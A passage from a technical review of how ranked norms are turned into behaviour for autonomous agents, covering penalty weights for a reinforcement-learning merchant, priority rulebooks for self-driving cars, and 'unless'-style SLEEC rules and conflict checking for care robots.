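An automaton detects each violation and then resets, so that later violations count too. Without the reset, a merchant that had already entered one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

### From a ranking to penalties

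In 2024, the researchers set the penalties by trial and error. Their "ordered" version of the bolt computes them in five steps:

1. The designer writes a violation formula for each norm and ranks the norms from first to last. The program translates the formulas into automata and combines them with the model of the game, much as the vacuum robot's planner does.
2. Each norm becomes a separate objective, which yields −1 whenever the merchant violates that norm. Every policy then has several expected values: its earnings, and a discounted count of violations for each norm.
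3. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that would be best under some choice of positive penalties. No penalties could make the agent prefer a policy outside this set.
4. From the set, the program picks the policy that comes first in the strict order, comparing policies by their discounted counts of violations.
5. A linear program, which minimizes a sum subject to linear conditions, finds the penalties with the smallest total that still make the chosen policy the best.

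For two norms with penalties r₁ and r₂, the condition in the last step is

E* − r₁v₁* − r₂v₂* ≥ E − r₁v₁ − r₂v₂ + ε

for every other policy in the set. E stands for a policy's expected earnings, v₁ and v₂ for its discounted counts of violations, and ε for a small positive margin. The asterisks mark the chosen policy.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties follows the ranking, and that a policy that follows the ranking always exists, even when the norms conflict. An agent with such a policy may still violate norms, but it keeps the discounted violation counts as low as the ranking allows. The proofs don't guarantee that an agent will find the optimal policy before its training stops.

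### Three tests

In the first test, the norm to reach the market by sunset ranks above the norm to avoid dangerous areas. The two conflict because every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. Given only the danger norm, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. Given both norms, it crosses the first dangerous area and reaches the market in time. It avoids a second dangerous area, although the route through it offers more resources.

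The second test adds a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires the merchant to unload its goods if bandits attack it in a dangerous area. The researchers made the merchant keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. It unloaded there and stayed out of the second. The order of these two norms makes no difference.

In the third test, the merchant may not take wood from trees. After 15 steps, a new permission lets it take wood if it is carrying none. The permission enters the bolt as a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant passes the first tree, takes wood from the second and then obeys the prohibition again. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can switch norms on and off without retraining it. At most, the designer has to solve the linear program again, which takes relatively little computation.

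| Test | Norm | Penalty set by hand (2024) | Computed penalty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market by sunset (ranked first) | 50 | 15.5 |
| Conflict | Avoid dangerous areas (ranked second) | none | 57.5 |
| Contrary-to-duty | Avoid dangerous areas | 5 | 2.9 |
| Contrary-to-duty | Unload if attacked there | 120 | 67.7 |
| Later permission | Take no wood | 100 | 88.1 |
| Later permission | Exception when carrying no wood | −100 | −88.1 |

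The hand-set penalty of 50 comes from a test in which the deadline was the only norm. Computing the two penalties for the conflict took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. The other computations were much easier.

### Why the higher norm has the smaller penalty

The deadline ranks above the danger norm, but its penalty is little more than a quarter as large. The following explanation is an inference from the formulas and the linear program's condition.

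One reason is that the merchant's earnings affect how large each penalty has to be. The merchant sells its goods at the market, so it already has an incentive to go there, and the deadline penalty only has to be large enough to settle the choice. The second dangerous area lies on the richer route, so the danger penalty has to outweigh the extra resources on that route.

Suppose, for simplicity, that nothing is discounted, that going to market violates the danger norm once, and that staying at home misses one deadline. Going then incurs 57.5 points in penalties and staying incurs 15.5. The merchant goes if the trip earns more than the difference of 42 points.

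The other reason is that a missed deadline may count more than once, so the penalty each time can be smaller. Because the automaton has reset, each further step on the home square after sunset fits the violation formula again. A merchant that stays home after dark could therefore incur the 15.5 penalty repeatedly, while one that crosses a dangerous area incurs the 57.5 penalty only for the steps it spends there.

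The contrary-to-duty test supports this reading. It uses the same danger norm, but the penalty is 2.9 instead of 57.5. A merchant that enters the second dangerous area in this test must either give up its goods or incur a penalty of 67.7 for keeping them. That probably makes the area unattractive already, so the danger norm needs to add only a small penalty.

A weight therefore doesn't measure a norm's importance. An inspector who saw only the penalties from the first test would conclude that the designer cared far more about bandits than about the deadline, when the opposite was true. The weights also aren't unique. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues returned to the merchant with a different method for finding weights and got different numbers but the same policy. An operator who wants a record of its priorities should keep the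 ranking and have a program derive the weights from it.

### When a strict order has equivalent weights

If the agent has a finite number of policies to choose from, finite weights can always reproduce a strict order. A designer can find large enough weights by starting with the lowest-priority norm and working up. Suppose earnings can vary by at most 100 points, and the agent can violate the lower of two norms at most ten times. Without discounting or chance, violations come in whole numbers, so a weight of 101 on the lower norm ensures that no gain in earnings can make up for one more violation. Earnings and lower-norm penalties together can then vary by at most 100 + 10 × 101 = 1,110 points, so a weight of 1,111 on the higher norm is enough.

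Weights from this recipe rise steeply with rank, which may be why people mistake them for degrees of importance. They are far larger than necessary because the recipe accounts for combinations of gains and losses that no actual policy offers. The linear program covers only the policies that exist.

Turning a strict order into weights is harder when options vary continuously, as speeds and steering angles do. Neufeld and colleagues write that suitable weights exist whenever some option is best under the strict order, and cite a 1983 paper by Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster. This claim is too broad, since the title of that paper includes the word "counterexamples".

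A problem is convex if any blend of two possible plans is also possible. For convex problems, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights are right exactly when no possible plan has a lower weighted total than the plan the strict order selects. (MPC, or model predictive control, means planning a short way ahead and replanning at every step.) For many convex problems, a computer can check this condition quickly.

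One of their examples has two quantities, each between 0 and 10. The first earns 2 points per unit and the second earns 1. The higher rule limits the sum of the two to 8, and the lower rule limits the first quantity to 3. The strict order selects 3 and 5. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over each limit, any two weights of at least 1 give the same answer, including equal weights. (An agent can comply with both rules here, so the example doesn't involve a conflict.)

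If the penalty is the square of the excess, no finite weights reproduce the strict order. The square of a tiny excess is so small that the agent always gains by going slightly over the limit. In the example, the sum exceeds the limit by 1 / (2w), where w is the weight of the higher rule. This excess is 0.05 for a weight of 10 and 0.005 for a weight of 100, and it never reaches zero. A designer who prefers squared penalties because they are smooth has to accept small breaches of even the highest rule.

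Hajieghrary and colleagues also computed weights for simulated driving with three tiers of rules, covering safety, traffic law and comfort. Engineers usually give such tiers widely separated weights, such as 100:10:1. In nine of eleven types of scenario, the computed weights had ratios of about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. Nearly equal weights may not have been necessary, because the method picks a point in the middle of the workable region. In three of the nine cases, that point was the midpoint of the range the researchers allowed, from 1 to 100 million, so many other weights would presumably have worked. The usual ratios failed in two types of scenario, where comfort needed a weight of at least about 89 but received only 10.

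The car's weights also stopped being valid quickly. The researchers examined 14 types of scenario and found none in which one set of weights stayed valid at every moment they sampled. In one drive, they checked every tenth of a second, and only 9 of 82 sets were still valid at the next check. The merchant avoids this problem because its policy covers the whole game in advance, whereas the car faces a new planning problem whenever the traffic changes. The car could optimize one tier after another, which follows the order without weights. In the researchers' unoptimized software, this took a median of 10.85 seconds per decision, compared with 1.14 seconds for a single weighted calculation.

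### One ranking, one small map

The merchant's penalties are valid only for the map on which the program computed them. If a poor harvest cut the trip's earnings to 40 points in the simplified sums above, going to market would come to 40 − 57.5 = −17.5, and staying at home would come to −15.5. The merchant would stay at home and violate the norm that ranks first, although nobody had changed the ranking. Similarly, an operator that moved a robot to another building would have to recompute the weights.

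That may not be possible. The number of policies in step 3 can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each added norm multiplies the number of states, as with the vacuum robot. Value iteration also requires the probability that each action leads to each outcome, so the designer needs a model of the environment even though the agent learns without one. Neufeld and colleagues consider the computation infeasible for Pac-Man, so they search for weights by training agents under many combinations of penalties and scoring what the agents do. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations and trained five agents on each. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one core. The search is practical, but it loses the guarantee that the agent will follow the ranking.

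The method also requires a total order, so the designer must rank every norm against every other. Neufeld and colleagues say it can be extended to some partial orders, but they don't show how. An operator with forty house rules and an unknown number of community norms would have to compare many pairs that may never conflict. And if safety ranks first, the problem of tiny risks remains, because the weights only reproduce the strict order.

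## Ranked measures of violation: rulebooks for self-driving cars

Unlike the merchant's ranking, a rulebook lets a designer leave some pairs of norms unranked. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, built rulebooks to combine traffic law, liability for accidents, ethics and local driving culture in one specification. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with simplified versions of the company's rules. The company's cars used about 15 rules at the time. The engineers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

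### Rules as measurements

Each rule in a rulebook is a violation measure, a function r that gives every outcome x a number r(x), with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome covers everything that happens during a stretch of driving, including what other road users do. A rule can express a traffic law, a local habit or the wish to arrive soon. Engineers can write the function by hand or fit it to recorded driving.

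The choice of function matters most when the car cannot avoid breaking the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. If the function returns 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, it does not favour a small excess over a large one when the car has to speed. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. These measures can rank the same options differently. In an invented example, a car can escape a danger by driving at 50 km/h for ten seconds or at 90 km/h for five. Driving at 90 km/h is the smaller violation by the first measure (5 seconds against 10), but the larger by the second (5 × 45 = 225 against 10 × 5 = 50). For collisions with people, they propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

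A rulebook has no hard constraints. Every outcome stays in the comparison, however bad, because a moving car has to do something even when all its options are terrible.

### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

Formally, a rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a ranking that allows ties and also pairs that are not ranked against each other. It ranks outcomes by the following definition:

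Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does.

A better result on a higher rule makes up for a worse result on a lower one. Outcome x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

If the designer ranks all the rules in a single chain, this definition gives the strict order of the earlier sections. Suppose x violates the highest rule on which x and y differ less than y does. Every rule on which x does worse ranks lower, so x's improvement on this rule outweighs them all. Since y does no better than x on any higher rule, nothing outweighs its greater violation here, and x is better whatever the lower rules measure.

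When two rules have equal rank, doing better on one does not make up for doing worse on the other. If they are the only rules, x is at least as good as y only when it does at least as well on both. A designer who wants the car to trade them off can replace them with a single rule, such as the weighted sum a·r₁ + b·r₂ with positive weights a and b. The sum keeps every preference on which the two rules agreed, because a smaller violation of either makes it smaller. nuTonomy's engineers combined a rule against changing lanes close to a junction with a rule against sharp turns in this way. Weights therefore apply only among rules of the same rank, as they do within the levels of Hatschka and colleagues.

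### Four ways past an obstacle

The main example in the paper is a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories, and four rules apply:

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
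| d: cross it and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

A 1 means that the trajectory violates the rule. The blockage rule ranks highest and the path-length rule lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them but are not ranked against each other.

Trajectories b, c and d are all better than a because they avoid the blockage, and no rule ranks above blockage. Trajectory c is better than d because it does better on length and they tie on every other rule. Trajectories b and c are unranked because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and the only rule above either of those is blockage, on which they tie. Trajectories b and d are unranked for the same reason. Since a and d are each worse than another trajectory, the car can choose either b or c.

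If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order becomes c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues got the same two results from the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They measured clearance as the shortfall from a required distance.

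They regard the gap as an advantage because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. In practice, nuTonomy's developers kept adding priorities until the rules formed a single chain. Leaving the gap therefore postpones the decision and passes it to someone who may be less accountable than the regulator.

### Which collision to choose

Suppose the car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If a vehicle is also coming toward it in the other lane, both options end in a collision. For this case the engineers split the collision rule in two. The rule against collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above the rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane.

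To test this, they gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. The violation measure was the car's expected speed on impact. With one collision rule, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. With two collision rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

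Under the second rulebook, the car thus accepts a faster impact to avoid blame, even a much faster one, because the order is strict. A designer could prevent this by putting a rule about injuries above both collision rules, and the paper's sample hierarchy for a taxi has human safety at the top. Censi and colleagues write that priorities about safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

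### Why a new norm goes to the bottom

Designers can refine a rulebook step by step. The paper gives three operations and proves that each preserves every existing preference between outcomes:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by a weighted sum.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

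The obstacle example shows why a new rule has to go at the bottom of the ranking to be sure to preserve existing preferences. Suppose the operator learns after deployment that people in one street expect cars to keep well away from a market stall, and only trajectory d does so. If the new rule ranks below path length, c remains better than d because it is shorter. If it ranks above path length, d becomes better than c. If the operator leaves the new rule unranked, neither c nor d ranks above the other.

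But a rule at the bottom matters only when outcomes tie on every other rule, and two paths rarely have exactly the same length, so the norm about the stall would hardly ever change what the car does. In the sample hierarchy for a taxi, the lowest groups are comfort and progress towards the destination, so any community norm the car learned later would rank below both.

In the "Massachusetts left", which the paper mentions as a surprise for newcomers to Boston, the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green, and the oncoming drivers often allow it. If a car learned this courtesy after deployment, the norm would rank below progress. Waiting would delay the car by a second or two, so it would never wait out of courtesy. The collision rule would still make it brake for a driver who had already pulled out.

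When rules are added repeatedly, each new rule goes below the previous one, so the earliest always wins. This is the opposite of the maxim that the later norm prevails. If nuTonomy had added its remaining 185 or so rules this way, they would have been ranked in the order engineers thought of them.

The restriction also complicates the paper's proposal for an international rulebook to which each country adds local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. If a country added that rule at the bottom, driving on the correct side would rank below comfort. The international rulebook would need to include a rule about keeping to the correct side from the start, with the correct side specified for each country.

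Community norms can enter in a similar way, by setting a number inside an existing rule. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the clearance rule's minimum distance from data so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. The learned norm then has the rank of the clearance rule. They argue that this never compromises safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules rank higher. The ranking protects the rules above clearance but not clearance itself, so if local drivers pass parked cars with half a metre to spare, the car will learn to do the same.

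Changing the required distance can also reverse existing preferences. Suppose b passes the obstacle at 0.7 metres. If the required distance is one metre, b violates the clearance rule, and a rulebook that puts clearance first selects c. If it is half a metre, b violates only the path length rule, and the same rulebook selects b. This method also works only for norms about something the rulebook already measures, so the clearance rule could not express the Massachusetts left.

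### What re-ranking would cost

An operator can instead insert a new norm wherever it seems to belong. The operator then has to find out which earlier decisions have changed, because the new norm can override every rule ranked below it. Test results that depended on those decisions are out of date.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collect 19 driving rules and note that these can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sort the rules into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, rules about keeping to the road, rules that make the car predictable to others, and passenger comfort. Designers rank the groups, which have only 5,040 strict rankings, and every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. A new norm can join a group and take its rank, but existing preferences are then no longer guaranteed to survive.

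Chang and colleagues argue that the right order depends on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. To test this, they used a dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. One fixed order of the groups agreed with the human preferences about 81% of the time. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%.

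That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each order to fit the same preferences on which they scored it. They tried every permitted order and found none better, so re-ranking the groups removed at most about a quarter of the disagreements. Some of the rest come from people disagreeing with each other, since the median participant agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. The violation measures also matter, because 69 preferences changed under the same order when the researchers checked whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road.

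In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The fixed order made the car change lanes to keep its distance, but most people preferred it to hold its course, because the pedestrians had approached the car. The tuned order for this scenario ranks predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues also suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause, as nuTonomy's engineers did for collisions. This seems better than tuning the order, because a car with the tuned order would first have to recognize which scenario it was in, and would then rank predictability above clearance even where the car itself had come too close.

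### Planning with ranked rules

The definition compares two given outcomes, but a planner has to find a good one among countless possible outcomes, several times a second. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes an early planner from Motional, nuTonomy's successor. Any two of its rules must be either ranked or tied. The planner first tries to satisfy all the rules. If that is impossible, it relaxes them according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as it can. The same method can grade a completed drive, and the drive fails if the planner can find a trajectory that violates the rules less.

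The most direct way to follow a strict order of rules is to work level by level. The planner minimizes violations of the top rule, then minimizes violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and so on. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) tested this method with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, and it failed to find a plan in 51.3% of them. The failures came from the search rather than the order itself. The planner samples trajectories at random and discards any that do worse on the higher rules, and often none were left, even though the best plan from one level always meets the conditions for the next.

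Their alternative rounds each violation to one of a limited number of steps and packs the results into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In a small example, a car has five possible plans for passing a broken-down vehicle. Collisions take the value 0 or 1, lack of progress goes up to 7 and leaving the lane up to 3, so the score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane:

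| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The lower rules together can never add up to one step of a higher rule, so the plan with the lowest score is the one the strict order selects, and the car follows plan b. Rounding avoids the difficulty with continuous quantities from the previous section, but it causes small departures from the exact order. Plan c makes slightly more progress than plan a, so it ranks higher in the exact order. After rounding, the two tie on progress, and plan a ranks higher because it keeps to its lane better. Most passengers would probably prefer plan a too, since plan c never returns to its lane. In the scenarios where the level-by-level method found a plan, the two methods did almost equally well on the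 rules, but the single score took an average of 0.38 seconds and the level-by-level method took 4.9.

Another weakness of working level by level is that it settles the top rules without considering the lower ones, and can reach a position from which results on the lower rules cannot improve. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, therefore optimizes a weighted sum of all the rules and lets the weights diverge during the search. The paper uses five rules, which cover, in order of priority, collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, speed, arriving on time and lane keeping. The new method and the level-by-level one tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In two of the others, the level-by-level planner drove off the road and stopped.

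They also built 15 variants of a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Arriving on time ranks above lane keeping, so the car ought to change lanes. The new planner did so in 14 variants, and its result was preferable in 13. The level-by-level planner stayed behind the jam every time. But the new planner also briefly broke the speed limit in one variant and ended up on the hard shoulder in another. Averaged over all 15, it violated each of the top three rules more than the level-by-level planner did, a poor result for a method meant to respect their order. The weights may be partly responsible, because under the published formula each rule weighs only about 2.2 times as much as the next one down by the end of each 480-step search.

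Some engineers give up the strict priority order for speed. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a research planner from TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers with widely separated weights, but a large enough gain on a lower tier can still outweigh a violation on a higher one. Because the penalties are squared, the planner falls slightly short of full compliance even with the safety rules. It took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision in 150 simulated scenarios. It also records how far it relaxed each rule, so engineers can check this afterwards.

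All these planners require any gaps in the ranking of rules to be filled first. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a route planner that works with the gaps left in. It returns a set of routes, from which someone still has to choose. For every possible route, the set contains one that is at least as good, within a chosen tolerance. On the largest random networks, the planner was more than 100 times faster than an earlier exact method. Both were also tested on a road map with 321,270 junctions and four rules, one ranked above the other three, which were not ranked against each other. The exact method finished none of the cases within five minutes, while the new one finished all but the three largest. The top rule in that test was a random 0 or 1 for each stretch of road, so the test measured how well the method handles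 large maps, not whether it picks sensible routes.

The basic definition also assumes that the car knows how each trajectory will turn out. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), discussed in a later section, deals with uncertain outcomes.

### Traffic law and local custom

Most of these planners can rank a custom against a law, but many self-driving cars have no explicit ranking. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) says automated vehicles often break traffic law mainly because they learn driving behaviour from data. If the data come from human drivers, the car learns both their customs and their offences, and nobody has decided whether custom or law should take priority.

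Other designs instead treat traffic law as a hard constraint. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the relevant traffic rules and removes every manoeuvre that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. If a lorry broke down in such a zone, a car with this planner would wait behind it until someone moved it, while a car with nuTonomy's example rulebook would cross the line to pass.

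Several experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that automated vehicles should adapt to local conventions, such as who customarily gives way, but warned against copying unsafe habits. A rulebook can meet both concerns by ranking custom below safety and above comfort, provided the designer includes the custom from the start.

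Custom can also influence a car through the tests it has to pass. Engineers often score a planner partly on how closely it follows the path of a recorded human driver. Hajieghrary and colleagues scored this closeness separately from compliance with the other rules. On the two rules that measured closeness, their planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the human recording, which scores 100% by definition. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the average difference was only 0.04 points, although the planner did 2.3 points worse on the speed limit. A combined score would penalize a car for leaving the human's path even when the car's path was equally lawful.

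There is much less evidence from the road. Chang and colleagues describe two incidents. In one, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The first interpretation is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain because the Tesla's software may have taken the puddle for an obstacle, or copied human drivers who steer around puddles. A single manoeuvre is consistent with many rankings, and neither incident involved a local custom. An outsider would need records of many conflicts between custom and law, or the company's own list of priorities, to find out how its cars rank the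 two.

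## Rules with "unless" clauses: care robots

Some designers of care robots write a separate rule for each kind of situation instead of using a general ranking, as a rulebook does. They include the exceptions in each rule and try to settle conflicts before the robot starts work. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method and called the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

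A group of lawyers, ethicists, engineers, carers and users starts from broad principles such as dignity and works out what they mean for one robot. In adult care, dignity might mean using a resident's preferred title, leaving doors open so that people can get around by themselves, or helping with religious dress. The group writes a simple rule for each relevant ability of the robot, looks for concerns and conflicts, and adds exceptions to deal with them. The stakeholders argue in person beforehand, whereas the Jiminy advisor uses a program to compare the arguments of its stakeholders. Townsend and colleagues stress that applying a principle is never mechanical, and accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

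### The curtain rule

The standard example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,

- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this rule into ordinary logic. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o stand for an obligation to open the curtains, n for an obligation not to open them, and s for an obligation to explain. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes three statements:

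1. a ∧ d → o
2. a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
3. a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

No two of these conditions can hold at once, so the rule never conflicts with itself and needs no superiority relation. Researchers call the exceptions "defeaters", but they can impose a duty, whereas defeaters in defeasible logic only block a conclusion.

"Unless" means that at least one of two things is true, and possibly both. Troquard and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." Ana attends if she is not in Rome, but she might also attend remotely from Rome. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot to open them when the user is undressed. Only an added "in which case" clause can forbid that, so a designer who omits it leaves the user's privacy unprotected.

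### The order of the clauses is a priority

In the curtain rule, distress overrides privacy because the clause about distress comes last. The effect of swapping the two exceptions depends on how one reads a chain of them. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, a later exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier ones hold too. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a simpler reading, in which the last exception whose condition is true decides, whatever the earlier ones say. The two readings agree on the original rule but not on the swapped one:

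| User who asks | Original order | Swapped, later exceptions need the earlier ones | Swapped, last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | open | open | open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | open | open | open |
| Undressed, calm | closed | open | closed |
| Undressed, highly distressed | open | closed | closed |

Under the first reading, the swapped rule treats each of the two undressed users as it should treat the other. Under the second, it puts privacy above distress. The order of the clauses therefore acts as an implicit ranking.

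The readings can also differ without any swap. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case it need not do anything. If nobody is nearby and the temperature is 40 °C, the drone must sound the alarm under the first reading but not under the second. The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to "if … then … else" because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way, but they may not all have read such rules the same way.

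In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) use Troquard and colleagues' translation for a rule governing a robot in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they would like to continue. Finally, if the exercise has caused physical problems, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

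A patient who completes every repetition and then feels chest pain does not meet the first exception, so under this rule the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who merely lacked motivation. They leave severe problems to the robot's main program. But most readers would expect a final clause about injury to apply to anyone injured.

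### Finding conflicts before the robot starts work

The order of clauses settles conflicts within one rule, but two rules can still conflict with each other. A tool by Getir Yaman and colleagues compares rules in pairs. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check a whole set of rules at once. Their tool works with histories, which are sequences of events with times and sensor readings. A solver tests a rule for conflict by searching for a history in which the rule is triggered and the robot obeys every rule in the set. If there is none, triggering the rule always leads to a violation. The solver tests for redundancy by searching for a history in which the robot breaks this rule but obeys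 all the others. If there is none, deleting the rule changes nothing.

The tool looks for four kinds of problem:

- Conflict: one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request.
- Redundancy: the 30-minute rule adds nothing if other rules already make the robot signal immediately and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. With a limit of 40 minutes, it would matter again.
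- Over-restriction: after a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It has to leave after 25 minutes at the latest, so it cannot stay for the 30 minutes that the stakeholders want.
- Insufficiency: the robot can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent, such as opening the curtains on an undressed user when the rules only say when to open them.

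Some conflicts depend on timing. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the ban ends 5 minutes before the deadline. If it comes 10 minutes after the call, the ban lasts until the deadline, and the robot cannot comply unless it has already opened the curtains. People reading the two rules side by side could easily miss this conflict.

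Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules for nine case studies, including care robots and drones that detect tree disease. The rules contained 62 problems. When the solver proves that no suitable history exists, the tool extracts the rules responsible from the proof and displays them in the stakeholders' own notation. A later version, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), adds an editor that highlights the cause of each problem.

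Detecting a conflict between rules does not resolve it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with wearable health sensors who asks for privacy and for monitoring to stop while the assessed risk is high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another forbids it because the patient has not consented. The researchers leave such cases to negotiation among the stakeholders, who can trade off "soft ethics", such as privacy and autonomy, but not "hard ethics", such as safety and certification requirements. This amounts to a two-level ranking applied by people rather than by the machine.

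### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

ALMI is a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. It helps them cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in emergencies. Calinescu and colleagues use two of its rules to show how checking works:

- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

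Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then always has at least a minute in which it may call if the alarm sounds after the fall.

After the repair, the fall rule protects a user's refusal of help for only one minute. A conflict also remains if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds, and a minute and a half later the user hurries to the door, falls and refuses help. If the robot has not called yet, the smoke rule gives it another 30 seconds to do so, but the fall rule forbids a call for the next 60. The robot can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but neither rule requires it to.

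A further exception for smoke would state directly that fire overrides a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues assume a similar exception when they describe how the robot would run. A program blocks forbidden calls unless there is a "higher-priority trigger", such as the smoke alarm. The rules don't include this ranking, so stakeholders who read only the rules would not know about it.

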